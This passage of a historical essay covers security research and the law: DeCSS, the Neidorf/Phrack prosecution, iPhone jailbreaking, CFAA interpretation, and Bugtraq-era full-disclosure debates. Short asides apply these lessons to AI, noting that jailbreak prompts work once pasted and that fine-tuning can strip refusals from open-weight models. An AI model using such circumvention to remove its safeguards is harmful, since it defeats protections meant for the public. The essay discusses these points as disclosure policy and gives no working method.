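Corley argued that computer code is speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that code can be speech, since programmers read it and learn from it. But a program can take effect at the click of a mouse, while a recipe has no effect until a person understands it and acts on it. The court compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan written on it. The government could restrict the key because of what it opened, even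 if the slogan was protected. The court upheld the ban on both posting DeCSS and knowingly linking to it.

A jailbreak prompt would be hard to classify this way because it is ordinary language that people can read and discuss, but it also takes effect as soon as someone pastes it into a chatbot.

DeCSS stayed on the internet after the studios won in court. The trial judge had acknowledged that it was widely available, but hoped his decision would deter others. David Touretzky, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, kept an online gallery of programs and texts that expressed the same method, including a long poem in haiku. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in January 2003, and an appeals court acquitted him again that December. The studios could not change the encryption on millions of discs and players that people already owned, so they saved stronger protection for later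 formats such as Blu-ray.

### Threats to researchers: Felten and Sklyarov

Professional researchers were the next to come into conflict with section 1201. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and electronics companies, invited the public to attack technologies it was considering for protecting music. Four of the technologies were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording to identify it. SDMI offered up to $10,000 for a successful attack, but to collect the money a winner had to agree to keep the method confidential.

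Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had testified in the DeCSS trial, led a team that reported defeating all four watermarks. The team gave up its claim to the prize so that it could publish. In April 2001, shortly before a conference in Pittsburgh, a representative of SDMI and the recording industry sent the researchers a letter warning that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA. They withdrew the paper from the conference. In June they sued for a ruling that they had a right to publish, and the industry said it had never intended to take them to court. The team presented the paper in August without penalty, and in November a judge dismissed the suit because there was no longer a real dispute.

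Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, fared worse. He worked for ElcomSoft, a Moscow company whose program, sold for about $100, removed the restrictions from Adobe's e-books. The program was legal in Russia. On July 16, 2001, FBI agents arrested Sklyarov after he had spoken about the weaknesses of e-book protection at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. The charges concerned the program rather than his talk. Adobe had complained to the authorities, but a week after the arrest, facing protests, it called for his release. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody and had to stay in the United States until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against him in return for his testimony. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

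These cases suggest that section 1201 worked better against identifiable people with employers than against the spread of methods. It didn't stop DeCSS from spreading or, in the end, keep the watermark paper from being published. But a researcher planning a similar project had reason to worry about a lawsuit or an arrest, even if an acquittal was likely.

### The iPhone and the word "jailbreak"

Apple's first iPhone, which went on sale in June 2007, ran only software that Apple had approved and digitally signed. Jailbreaking the phone meant exploiting one or more vulnerabilities to switch off this check. Hackers managed it within weeks. David Wang, a college student who could not afford an iPhone and wanted to modify the cheaper iPod Touch, then adapted their Mac instructions for Windows users. Vice's *The Life, Death, and Legacy of iPhone Jailbreaking* credits the popularity of his "74-step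 jailbreak" with establishing the word. Jailbreaking was different from unlocking, which let a phone work with carriers other than AT&T. George Hotz, a 17-year-old, demonstrated an unlock in August 2007 after spending 500 hours on it.

People jailbroke the original iPhone because it lacked features they expected, such as games, copy and paste, a choice of wallpaper and a way to add programs from other developers. In February 2008 Jay Freeman launched Cydia, a store for unapproved software, months before Apple opened the App Store. Freeman said that by 2011 Cydia had 4.5 million weekly users and was bringing in $250,000 a year.

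The tools soon became very easy to use. In October 2007 a website called JailbreakMe began letting people jailbreak a phone by opening the site on it. The site exploited a flaw in how Apple's browser handled an image file. Pranksters jailbroke the display models in Apple's shops, and Apple blocked the site on the shops' Wi-Fi. Apple then patched the flaw, and the hackers looked for another. Steve Jobs called this "a cat and mouse game" and said he wasn't sure whether Apple was the cat or the mouse.

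Nicholas Allegra, a teenager known as Comex, released a new version of JailbreakMe on August 1, 2010, and Apple patched its vulnerabilities ten days later. When Allegra released another version in July 2011, Apple took nine days. Each release also showed criminals how to break into phones that their owners had not updated or had never jailbroken. Two former Apple employees told Vice that attackers had taken one version of JailbreakMe and changed only its last stage, so that it installed their software instead of Cydia. In 2011 Allegra also offered a patch for the flaw, but it could be installed only after jailbreaking, so other owners could not protect their phones until Apple released its fix nine days later.

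Apple argued in 2009 that jailbreaking violated copyright law, but it never sued a jailbreaker. On July 26, 2010, the Librarian of Congress exempted phone owners who jailbroke their devices to run lawfully obtained programs. The decision did not clearly protect Allegra or anyone else who distributed a jailbreaking tool, and it did not require Apple to cooperate. Jailbreaking still broke the license agreement and voided the warranty, according to MacRumors' *Two Major Cydia Repositories Shut Down as Jailbreaking Fades in Popularity* (2017). The Librarian extended the exemption to tablets in 2015, and AI researchers later petitioned for their own.

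Apple was more willing than AT&T had been to employ the people who attacked its products. It hired Allegra as an intern in August 2011, weeks after the last version of JailbreakMe came out, and other jailbreakers joined Apple or private security firms. Wang told Vice that a leading member of the iPhone Dev Team, the best-known jailbreaking group, had been an Apple engineer all along, which the others learned only later.

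### Why the jailbreaking scene shrank

Jailbreaking declined partly because Apple began to offer what users had jailbroken their phones to get. The App Store supplied games and other programs, and later versions of Apple's software included many of the jailbreakers' best ideas. Freeman said people had once jailbroken for "killer features" but now got "a small minor modification". As fewer people jailbroke their phones, developers had less reason to write software for jailbroken phones, which gave users less reason to jailbreak. Two of Cydia's main software collections closed in November 2017.

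Apple also made jailbreaking much harder. In 2016 its head of security, Ivan Krstić, said a jailbreak now required five to ten separate vulnerabilities. Anyone who found a full set could sell it in the growing exploit market, where brokers offered up to $1 million, five times the top reward in Apple's new bug bounty. In December 2016 Luca Todesco, a 19-year-old in northern Italy, jailbroke a Vice reporter's new iPhone 7 in his bedroom but had no plans to publish the method. A decade earlier he would probably have posted it online. The public therefore saw fewer jailbreaks, even though some people could still break into iPhones.

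The public jailbreaking scene faded gradually. In May 2020, a group called unc0ver released a jailbreak a week after Apple published iOS 13.5, according to the security company Sophos. Another exploit, checkm8, used a flaw in a chip's permanent memory, which Apple could not change on phones it had already sold. Apple left the vulnerable iPhones out of iOS 17 in 2023, so checkm8 could not be used to jailbreak that version. iDownloadBlog's *jailbreaking iPhones is officially a thing of the past* reports that iOS 17 still had no jailbreak when its successor came out a year later, and that interest collapsed.

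### What this implies for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer is in the cracker's position. The developer has no account to close, and the user can leave out any safety classifier that came with the model. The user may not need a jailbreak prompt either, because a modest amount of further training can remove much of the model's tendency to refuse. This retraining resembles a crack more than a prompt does, since one skilled person can do it and post the altered model for people who don't know how it was done.

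Apple regained control of most iPhones because their owners wanted new features and new phones, and the patches came with them. A developer of open-weight models can also release a better and safer version, and many users will switch, but those who want the unguarded version can keep their copy, and the developer can't update it. Delaying a break also helps a model developer less than it helped FTL. A game makes most of its money in its first year, so a later crack does little damage, but a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous for as long as that help is useful. The developer's most dependable protections therefore come before release, when it can still leave dangerous material out of the training data or decide not to publish the weights.

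## The Phrack prosecution and the computer crime laws

Ten years before the record industry threatened Edward Felten's team, federal prosecutors in Chicago put Craig Neidorf, a 20-year-old college student, on trial for publishing a telephone company's document in the electronic magazine Phrack. He faced up to 65 years in prison. The prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, when the defense showed that anyone could buy more detailed material from the telephone industry for $13.

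### The E911 document

Neidorf was 16 when he and a childhood friend started *Phrack*, whose name combines "phreak" and "hack". It was free, and 30 issues went out over computer networks between November 1985 and the end of 1989. Some articles explained how to get into computers or make free calls. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who advised Neidorf's lawyers as an expert witness, wrote in *The United States vs. Craig Neidorf* (1991) that investigators kept finding copies of *Phrack* among the evidence in other cases, and that one hacker told them *Phrack* had helped him get started.

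Robert Riggs, a member of the hacking group Legion of Doom, testified that in the summer of 1988 he got into a BellSouth computer through an account with no password. He copied a file about Enhanced 911 (E911), the system that routes emergency calls to the right dispatchers and shows them the caller's number and address. Riggs stored the file on Jolnet, a public system in Illinois, and in January 1989 he emailed it to Neidorf and asked him to disguise its origin. Neidorf removed the nondisclosure notice, names, locations and phone numbers, cut the text by more than half, and published it on February 24 under the byline "The Eavesdropper".

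The *Phrack* version, which the novelist Bruce Sterling reprinted in his 1992 book on the hacker raids, explains which office tests which circuit, who should chair the maintenance subcommittee, and whom to call when a dispatcher's screen goes blank. It contains no passwords or dial-up numbers and describes no vulnerability. In *The Civil Libertarians*, the last part of his book, Sterling thought that the document's jargon might help someone impersonate a telephone employee, as the phreak Randy had done with the switchman in Detroit. When the government made a similar argument, Denning replied that published literature already explained all the jargon.

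BellSouth waited nine months to report the theft of the file. Henry Kluepfel, a security manager for the regional telephone companies, learned in October 1988 that the file was on Jolnet. A federal judge later found that he told BellSouth and asked for instructions but got no response (Sparks, 1993, in *Steve Jackson Games, Inc. v. US Secret Service*). BellSouth did not have him report the theft to the Secret Service until July 1989. By then *Phrack* had published the file, and the company was calling it sensitive. Denning notes that nobody told the Secret Service about the delay.

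### The charges and the $79,449 estimate

A Secret Service agent visited Neidorf in January 1990. Neidorf believed he had done nothing wrong, so he answered questions and handed over files. He also admitted in writing that he had known the document was stolen. A grand jury indicted him two weeks later. By June he faced ten counts of wire fraud and transporting stolen property across state lines.

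The stolen property law applied only to goods worth at least $5,000, so the prosecutors had to put a value on a 12-page memo. A security manager at Southern Bell, a BellSouth subsidiary, calculated one by adding up what the company had supposedly spent to produce it. Labor came to $17,099, including $7,000 for a writer, $6,200 for the writer's supervisor and $721 for a week of typing. He then added the full price of the equipment: a $31,000 computer, $22,000 worth of publishing software, a printer, a monitor and an operating system. The total was $79,449, which BellSouth later reduced to $24,639.05.

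Neidorf asked Judge Nicholas Bua to dismiss the charges. *Judge Bua's Opinion on Motion to Dismiss* (1990), a transcript in the electronic newsletter Computer Underground Digest, shows that the government admitted it was on "uncharted waters". No court had decided whether sending confidential text from one computer to another counted as transporting stolen goods. Bua ruled that it could, since the same text printed on paper would have qualified. The following year, a federal appeals court took the opposite view in a case about stolen computer code.

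Bua also rejected Neidorf's argument that the First Amendment protected him as a publisher. In the ruling, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Intro to the Law; Wire Fraud* (2023), he distinguished Neidorf from newspapers that had lawfully obtained the information they published. Neidorf allegedly knew the file was stolen and had joined a scheme to steal and distribute such files. If so, the fact that his crime involved speech did not excuse it. The allegation of a joint scheme was therefore essential. In 2001 the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because he had played no part in recording it.

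One count concerned material closer to an exploit, three guides to breaking into computers published in issue 22 of *Phrack*. The guides covered weak passwords and default accounts and included a password-cracking program. Denning compared them with the professional literature and found them no more dangerous. Bell Laboratories researchers had published a paper on password weaknesses in 1979, and system managers could freely download a similar cracking program to test their own users' passwords. But she saw a difference in purpose. One of the guides told readers that "you have to actually hack" and advised them to alter system files to avoid detection.

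### How the case collapsed

John Nagle, a programmer who had never seen a copy of *Phrack*, was looking for robotics books in a Stanford bookstore when he found a book with a whole chapter on E911. He posted an ironic comment online about a student facing prison for publishing much less. The comment got him introduced to Neidorf's lawyers, and he collected a stack of public documents for them.

The trial opened on July 23, 1990. The prosecutor, William Cook, called the file a "road map" to a system on which lives depended, but he had arranged for the jury never to see the file. Neidorf's lawyer, Sheldon Zenner, cross-examined the BellSouth employee responsible for the procedures described in the file. He showed her two pamphlets that anyone could order through a toll-free number, for $13 and $21. She had never seen them, but agreed that they were also road maps to E911 and contained more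 information than *Phrack* had printed. She also testified that BellSouth routinely stamped every document it wrote with a nondisclosure notice. Riggs's testimony did not support a conspiracy either.

By the morning of Friday, July 27, prosecutors had offered to let Neidorf plead guilty to a misdemeanor, but he refused. Cook went through the file paragraph by paragraph with Nagle and Denning, asking where each fact had already appeared in public. He then dropped all the charges. Neidorf's defense had cost about $100,000. Denning blamed the government for relying on experts who worked for the supposed victim, and thought neutral experts might have prevented the indictment.

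The collapse of the case left Bua's rulings in place, and no jury decided whether a publisher could go to prison for printing a stolen file that really was secret and dangerous.

### Operation Sundevil and Steve Jackson Games

Neidorf's case was one of several in a wider crackdown. On May 8, 1990, about 150 Secret Service agents, with local police, raided sites across the country in Operation Sundevil, a two-year investigation led from Arizona. Press reports collected by Computer Underground Digest differ slightly, giving 27 or 28 search warrants in 12 to 16 cities, with 40 to 42 computers and 23,000 disks seized. The main targets were people who used stolen credit card numbers and long-distance codes. *Government Targets Computer Hackers*, a news story from the next day, reported three arrests, all for unrelated offenses.

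The raid that did the most to discredit the crackdown had taken place two months earlier, as part of Cook's investigation in Chicago. Loyd Blankenship had posted the E911 file on Phoenix, a hacker bulletin board he ran from his home in Austin, Texas. He worked for Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games, and helped run its bulletin board. On March 1 agents searched the company and took three computers and more than 300 disks, including the drafts of *GURPS Cyberpunk*, a book nearly ready for publication. They kept most of the material until late June, although they could have copied it within hours. The government never charged the company or Blankenship.

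The company sued and won. Judge Sparks found that the agent in charge had not spent the few hours needed to learn that the company was a legitimate publisher, and did not know of the federal law that protects publishers' unpublished work from seizure. The warrant affidavit had called the E911 file a computer program and repeated the $79,449 figure. Sparks considered the affidavit "simply sloppy" but legally sufficient. Steve Jackson Games' *Formation documents and mission statement for the EFF* records Jackson's estimate of the company's losses as $125,000. Sparks awarded the company $51,040 for expenses and lost profits, and found that the publicity had increased its sales after 1990.

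### The Electronic Frontier Foundation

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends civil liberties in computing, began with a different investigation. In May 1990 an FBI agent visited John Perry Barlow, a Wyoming rancher and lyricist for the Grateful Dead, to ask who had been mailing out stolen Apple source code. Barlow wrote about the visit on the WELL, an online community whose members were angry about the raids on hackers. Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, had faced similar questioning and flew to Wyoming to see Barlow in June. In July they announced the EFF with John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems.

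The EFF helped Neidorf mainly through Kapor, who had put Nagle in touch with the defense. Bua rejected the EFF's constitutional arguments. The EFF also represented Steve Jackson Games, in what it describes as the first ruling that email deserves at least as much protection as telephone calls. That description is generous, because Sparks found violations of the laws on stored messages and publishers' materials but not of the wiretap law. Sterling notes that the EFF did nothing for a woman known as Kyrie, whom Cook's team had convicted of telephone fraud.

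### The case for the prosecutions

Many of the crimes had victims, as Kyrie's case shows. She collected stolen long-distance codes and read them out on companies' voice-mail systems. About 150 followers listened to the codes there and paid her in stolen credit card numbers or cash. They sometimes left so many messages that a company could not use its own system. She was sentenced to 27 months in prison.

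Corey Lindsly, a programmer in Portland, Oregon, got into AT&T computers that supported long-distance service. The managers of 17 machines spent more than 520 hours repairing the damage. Lindsly admitted disconnecting people's phones, swapping neighbors' numbers and changing home lines so that a recording demanded 25 cents for a call. He regarded these as harmless pranks. An AT&T security manager said Lindsly could have severely disrupted the nation's telephone service. *The Hacker Crackdown* (Sterling, 1992) describes another intruder, who diverted calls for a Florida probation office to a phone-sex line in New York.

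Investigators also had reason to worry about Blankenship's bulletin board, which had carried a request for hackers to send in passwords for what looked like a decryption project. Sparks called Kluepfel's concerns about it legitimate. A telephone company could not reasonably wait for someone to disable an emergency line before calling the police.

These arguments justify prosecuting people who broke into computers, such as Riggs, who pleaded guilty in Atlanta and went to prison for 21 months. They are much weaker grounds for prosecuting Neidorf, who had not broken into anything. Even against intruders, the government sometimes relied on dubious valuations. A teenager known as Shadowhawk was sentenced to nine months and fined $10,000 after a court accepted AT&T's claim that an experimental program he had copied was worth $1 million, although it was not on sale.

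### What "without authorization" means

By the time of his trial, Neidorf no longer faced charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal law against hacking. The first indictment included three counts under a CFAA clause that bans trafficking in information that lets people into a computer without authorization, when done with intent to defraud. The clause was a poor fit for a file that contained no passwords, and the second indictment left those counts out.

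The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or who "exceed authorized access". Congress left the first phrase undefined and defined the second as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled" to obtain or alter. The act originally covered mainly government and bank computers and crimes that crossed state lines, but since 1996 it has covered practically every computer on the internet. Companies have also been able to sue under it since 1994.

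Under the laws of 1990, entering a computer through an account with no password was unauthorized, just as breaking in with a stolen password was. Denning thought entering without a password should be at most a misdemeanor if the owner had ignored basic precautions and the damage was small. In 1991, an appeals court extended the idea of unauthorized access in the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had disabled thousands of computers in 1988. Morris had legitimate accounts on some of the networked machines, but the court held that exploiting flaws in their mail and user-lookup programs was unauthorized because he had not used those programs for their intended function.

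Prosecutors later argued that breaking a website's terms of service could be a crime too, because a user who broke them no longer had permission to use the site. In 2008 the government used this theory against Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a false MySpace profile to deceive a 13-year-old girl, who later killed herself. MySpace's terms required truthful information, and a jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors under the CFAA. The judge overturned the verdict in 2009 because the theory would have made criminals of countless people who had never read a site's terms. Appeals courts then disagreed for years over the similar question of whether employees broke the law by using a work database for a forbidden purpose.

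The Supreme Court settled the employees' question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a license plate database in exchange for money in an FBI sting. He was allowed to use the database, but only for police work. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded authorized access, because the law depends on whether a person may enter a particular area of a computer, not on why the person does so. The majority warned that the government's reading would make it a crime to read the news on an office computer against an employer's rules. But the court expressly left open whether a contract can put an area off limits, or only technical barriers such as passwords can.

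In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make such systems safer. It does not protect someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner. The department also ruled out charges based only on breaking a website's terms, for example by using a false name on a social network. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue, and the department can withdraw it without asking Congress. It therefore gives limited protection to a researcher whose tests of an AI model break the provider's terms.

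### What happened to publication

The prosecution ended Neidorf's career as a publisher but did not stop *Phrack*. The archive page for Phrack's *PWN/Part03* (1990) dates issue 31 to May 28, 1990, two months before the trial, and lists Crimson Death as the new editor. The archive now runs to issue 72. The E911 file spread further because of the case. Sterling estimates that hundreds or even thousands of people had copies while the court was keeping it from the jury.

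Raids had mixed effects on individual hackers. The Secret Service took equipment from Phiber Optik, a New York teenager, in January 1990. He bought a portable computer so that the police could not monitor his calls from home, and carried on, sometimes on live radio. Bulletin boards were more vulnerable because their operators had equipment to lose. Several closed after seizures, including Jolnet, and operators elsewhere began asking whether they had to check every file that users posted. Denning thought *Phrack*'s reports of arrests might have frightened some young readers away from crime and taught others to hide their tracks.

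The case gave publishers little guidance on handling a real vulnerability. Denning pointed to how the Association for Computing Machinery, the professional society that published her article, handled papers about security flaws. It printed them because knowledge of the flaws would lead to better designs. But it rejected articles that endorsed attacks, and it was willing to delay publication briefly if existing systems were at risk.

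## Bugtraq and the fight over full disclosure

Computer administrators had been arguing about how to handle vulnerabilities since November 2, 1988, when the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by Robert Morris, infected an estimated 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Administrators who worked out how to stop it had trouble telling the others, partly because many sites had disconnected for safety. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had Carnegie Mellon University set up a permanent emergency center, the Computer Emergency Response Team, which became CERT/CC.

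### Reports went in and nothing came out

CERT verified reports of vulnerabilities and passed them to the vendors, but it published nothing until a fix was ready. Schneier (2001) explained in his newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that this often failed because vendors had no reason to hurry while CERT kept the flaws secret. Many vulnerabilities stayed unfixed for years.

Administrators resented CERT's silence. Barry Shein, who ran an early commercial internet provider, complained in February 1994 that he had told CERT seven months earlier how intruders were capturing passwords sent over the network. CERT had only just issued a warning, and Shein wrote that intruders had by then broken into tens of thousands of sites. John Hawkinson (1994) replied that his provider had suffered the same attack in October and had announced it publicly, against CERT's advice. Many administrators wrote back that they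 had been attacked too.

Bennett Todd (1994) said his group no longer bothered to report flaws to CERT, which seemed satisfied once it had secretly told the vendors. Perry Metzger wanted CERT to trust him with details, but nobody there could tell him how to qualify. He called the person on the phone "as responsive as a rock".

Paul Vixie (1994), an engineer who maintained some of the internet's basic software, thought the hostility toward CERT was misplaced. He considered CERT useful if it could warn vendors before everybody knew about a flaw. But in his own outline of a typical case, many attackers were already using the flaw before anyone told CERT, and some vendors ignored CERT's warning. While CERT waited for patches, those attackers knew more about the flaw than the administrators they were attacking.

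### An open list

Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list in late 1993 for detailed discussion of security holes in Unix, the family of operating systems that ran most internet servers. Older lists such as Zardoz had admitted only people the organizers trusted, but anyone could join Bugtraq or read its archive. Hawkinson thought this open access was the important difference, since a reader didn't have to "be" anyone.

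Elias Levy, who used the name Aleph One, took over the list in 1996. In his rules, *Usage guidelines for BUGTRAQ* (1996), he invited subscribers to post exploit programs, patches, workarounds and their experiences with vendors. He also told them the list was for preventing the use of security holes, not for breaking into systems, but he could not know what a reader did with a program.

Subscribers wanted exploits for practical reasons. According to Schneier, a vendor could dismiss a vague warning as false and a technical description as theoretical, but could not easily dismiss a working exploit. Customers could also use the exploit to check whether the eventual patch worked. David Miller (1994) preferred 8lgm, a hacker group that published flaws, to CERT because 8lgm posed "a credible threat for near term disclosure" and vendors reacted to that threat.

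Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University who had analyzed the Morris worm, told the list that wide disclosure would make few of the slow vendors respond any faster. He also pointed out that many administrators had less than a year's experience with Unix and needed fixes they could apply without further help, which an exploit did not give them.

### A Solaris flaw from post to patch

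Both positions can be checked against a flaw from the summer of 1995, because the people involved argued publicly about the dates. It affected Solaris, Sun Microsystems' Unix system. A standard program called ps, which lists what a computer is running, briefly kept a temporary file in a directory that all users shared. On many machines, the directory's settings let any user delete other people's files. Someone who swapped the file at the right moment could gain the powers of root, the account that controls the whole machine.

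On August 14, *BUGTRAQ ALERT* (Chasin, 1995) described the flaw and provided both a workaround and an exploit in a single message. The workaround was a single change to the directory's settings. Most machines would lose the change when they restarted, so Chasin added a short script to restore it. The exploit first checked for the correct setting and, if it was already in place, printed a message congratulating the user on having the fix.

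The next day Michael Dilger (1995), a security engineer at Sun, confirmed on the list that the attack worked and told Chasin "good job". Australia's emergency team, which had learned of the flaw from Bugtraq, issued its own warning that day, *Incorrect permissions on /tmp may allow root access* (1995). CERT (1995) did not publish an advisory until August 29, and took most of its text from the Australian warning. Sun Microsystems (1995) released patches on September 14, in a bulletin that said it had reason to believe people were actively exploiting the flaw.

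Mark Graff, Sun's security coordinator, insisted that Chasin's post had "no effect on our schedule". He said Sun had been working on a patch since July and expected to release it the following week. The release came about three weeks later than that. Paul Ashton (1995), a consultant, replied that he had reported the problem to Graff at the end of May and received no answer. Another Sun employee had responded at once, but in Ashton's experience Sun issued a patch for a reported flaw only if someone posted about it on Bugtraq or a customer kept escalating the complaint. Ashton had escalated, and in early August he received a patch to evaluate. Sun released a patch with the same number to everyone else about six weeks later.

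The dates support Graff's claim that the work had begun before the post. They also support Ashton's claim that Sun moved under pressure, though the pressure came from a customer. They don't show that publication produced the patch sooner. The clearest benefit of publication was that administrators who had never heard of Ashton's complaint could protect their machines on August 14, a month before Sun's patch. However, it also gave attackers a working program for that month.

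### Culp against "information anarchy"

In 2001 a series of worms, including Code Red and Nimda, spread through computers running Microsoft and other software. Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, blamed the people who had published exploits. In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (2001), he wrote that someone had published step-by-step instructions for exploiting the vulnerabilities used by all five worms he named. He said the worms also used the published techniques and, in some cases, the same file names and identical code.

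Levy had disputed part of this in August, before Culp's essay came out. In *Full Disclosure is a necessary evil* (2001), he noted that Code Red was based on an earlier worm, whose author had exploited a flaw with no public details. Code Red itself used a more sophisticated method than the one published by eEye, the security company that reported the flaw. Levy accepted that the announcement had triggered the worm, but thought Microsoft's own advisory was just as likely to have done so. His evidence concerned only Code Red and does not refute Culp's point about worms that contained copied code.

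Culp also wrote that administrators needed a patch and did not need to know how an attack worked, just as someone with a headache needs an aspirin and not an explanation of headaches. This is reasonable for a person with one computer and a working patch. The Register (2001) replied that administrators of larger networks could not personally check every device, and needed exploit code to find the vulnerable ones. In a message to Bugtraq, Levy (2001) asked how customers would verify a patch without details, when some vendors needed several attempts to get one right. He also asked who would decide which security companies could see the details, and what would happen if the vendor had gone out of business. The flaw behind Code Red's predecessor had stayed mostly secret, and few makers of scanning tools had added a test for it.

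Culp had good evidence that publicity had not made users protect themselves. Vendors had issued patches for the flaws as much as a year before the worms arrived, but few people had installed them. However, supporters of full disclosure had mainly wanted to put pressure on vendors, and Culp offered little on that point. He warned that if openness kept leading to attacks, vendors would have to "find other ways to protect their customers". Schneier noticed that Culp never promised to quickly fix flaws that people reported to him privately.

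Schneier himself replied with an idea he called the window of exposure, which he pictured as a graph of the danger from a single vulnerability over time. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw, and it rises as someone discovers it, word spreads and someone announces it. It jumps when someone writes a tool that automates the attack, because people with no skill can use the tool and copies are free. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, since many people don't install it. The aim is to minimize the area under the curve, either by keeping the danger low through secrecy or by shortening its duration through full disclosure.

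He believed that eight years of full disclosure had made vendors fix flaws much faster and had helped more than it hurt. He was judging from experience, because researchers had hardly begun to measure the effects. Levy wrote that detailed disclosure benefited people who took security seriously and, in the short term, hurt those who did not keep up.

Schneier nevertheless agreed with Culp on several things. He wanted whoever found a flaw to give the vendor a few weeks' notice, and he called it irresponsible, possibly criminal, to distribute easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems if exploiting them would cause serious harm. He defended demonstration code, though he admitted that the difference between a harmful tool and a useful one was sometimes "merely marketing".

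The prompt that demonstrates a jailbreak is also the tool for carrying it out. A researcher who doesn't want to give attackers a working jailbreak has to describe the method in general terms or leave out the prompt.

### Hackers who wanted the exploits kept private

Microsoft opposed publication, and so did some hackers who wanted to keep breaking into computers. From about 1999, some of these hackers campaigned under the name Anti-Security, or antisec, against publishing exploits that were not already public. They said that Bugtraq armed "script kiddies", people who used attack tools without understanding them, and that security companies published flaws to frighten customers into buying protection.

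The second complaint had some basis. Schneier, who ran a security company himself, was tired of companies that published vulnerabilities to sell their products. Full disclosure had also helped hackers' careers, which antisec's supporters saw as selling out. *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman's history of hackers who became security professionals, argues that openly publishing vulnerabilities helped these hackers establish themselves as trustworthy experts.

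Under antisec's remedy, those who found a flaw would keep it among themselves. The vendor would not learn of it and its customers could not defend against it, while the finders could go on using it. The finders also could not count on keeping it secret. Levy listed several exploits that had leaked to the underground from small groups of professionals, and antisec's circle was no better protected. Some antisec members attacked security researchers and published their private files. In July 2009, people using the antisec name broke into ImageShack, an image-hosting site, and replaced users' pictures with a manifesto against full disclosure.

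### Deadlines as a compromise

Most researchers settled on a position between Culp's and Bugtraq's, in which the vendor got time to fix a flaw but could not delay publication forever. Rain Forest Puppy, the hacker who first publicly described SQL injection, wrote an influential version in 2000. Under his RFPolicy, a vendor had five working days to answer a report and then had to keep the finder informed. The finder could publish if the vendor went silent, but was supposed to wait if the vendor stayed in touch and had good reasons for delay.

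In October 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch. This addressed the main complaint of the 1990s, that CERT/CC was too slow, but created a new one because paying subscribers learned of flaws immediately. Levy joked that for $2,500 a year any malicious hacker with a business name and a post office box could get advance notice. Microsoft was proposing 30 days of secrecy at about the same time, and Schneier thought a privileged group of insiders would cause problems under either plan.

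In February 2002 Steve Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake tried to formalize such customs. In their draft, *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, they asked vendors to acknowledge a report within seven days and try to fix the flaw within 30. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards. Members objected that the group's job was to specify how machines communicate, not how researchers and companies should behave, and Christey and Wysopal withdrew the draft. In 2003 a coalition that Culp had announced in 2001 published guidelines with a similar timetable.

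The word "responsible" was contentious because it implied that anyone who published without the vendor's approval was irresponsible. Microsoft dropped the word in a July 2010 post called *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* and invited researchers to comment on the change.

Google put much more pressure on vendors to meet the deadline. Its Project Zero team, announced in 2014, searches for flaws in Google's and other companies' products and gives each vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 the team published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft protested that the decision felt like a "gotcha". Google kept the deadline but soon added a 14-day extension for vendors about to release a patch.

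Since 2021, Project Zero has waited 30 days after a patch before publishing the technical details, if the vendor patches the flaw within the 90 days. With that change, the team in effect accepted Culp's point that a patch protects nobody until people install it. For flaws that attackers are already using, it gives vendors only seven days to patch. In 2025 it began a trial of naming the affected vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw.

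The International Organization for Standardization published a standard on vulnerability disclosure, ISO/IEC 29147, in 2014. It describes how vendors should receive reports and issue advisories, but sets no universal deadline. Governments have since required some of these practices. Cattell and colleagues note that US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure.

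### Cisco, Boston and the courts

Some organizations still preferred to stop people who found flaws from speaking. Michael Lynn, an employee of Internet Security Systems, had found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, which direct much of the internet's traffic. Many engineers had assumed that an attacker could at most crash one. Cisco had already patched the flaw he used, but it did not want him to explain the technique at the Black Hat conference in July 2005, and his employer agreed to cancel the talk. Workers cut his slides out of the printed conference books.

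Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway, leaving out details that an attacker would have needed. Cisco and his former employer sued him the same day. He settled the next day by agreeing not to discuss the work again and to hand over his materials. His slides still soon circulated on the internet, and far more people heard about Cisco's problem than could have attended the talk. Within months he was working for Juniper, Cisco's main competitor.

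Three years later, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a talk at DEF CON on weaknesses in the Boston transit system's tickets and cards. They intended to leave out key details. Two days before the talk, the transit authority sued them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a judge ordered them to say nothing that would help anyone ride for free. The order came too late to keep the slides secret, because the organizers had already given attendees a disc containing them. The authority also attached the students' confidential report to its own public court filing, revealing more than the students had planned to.

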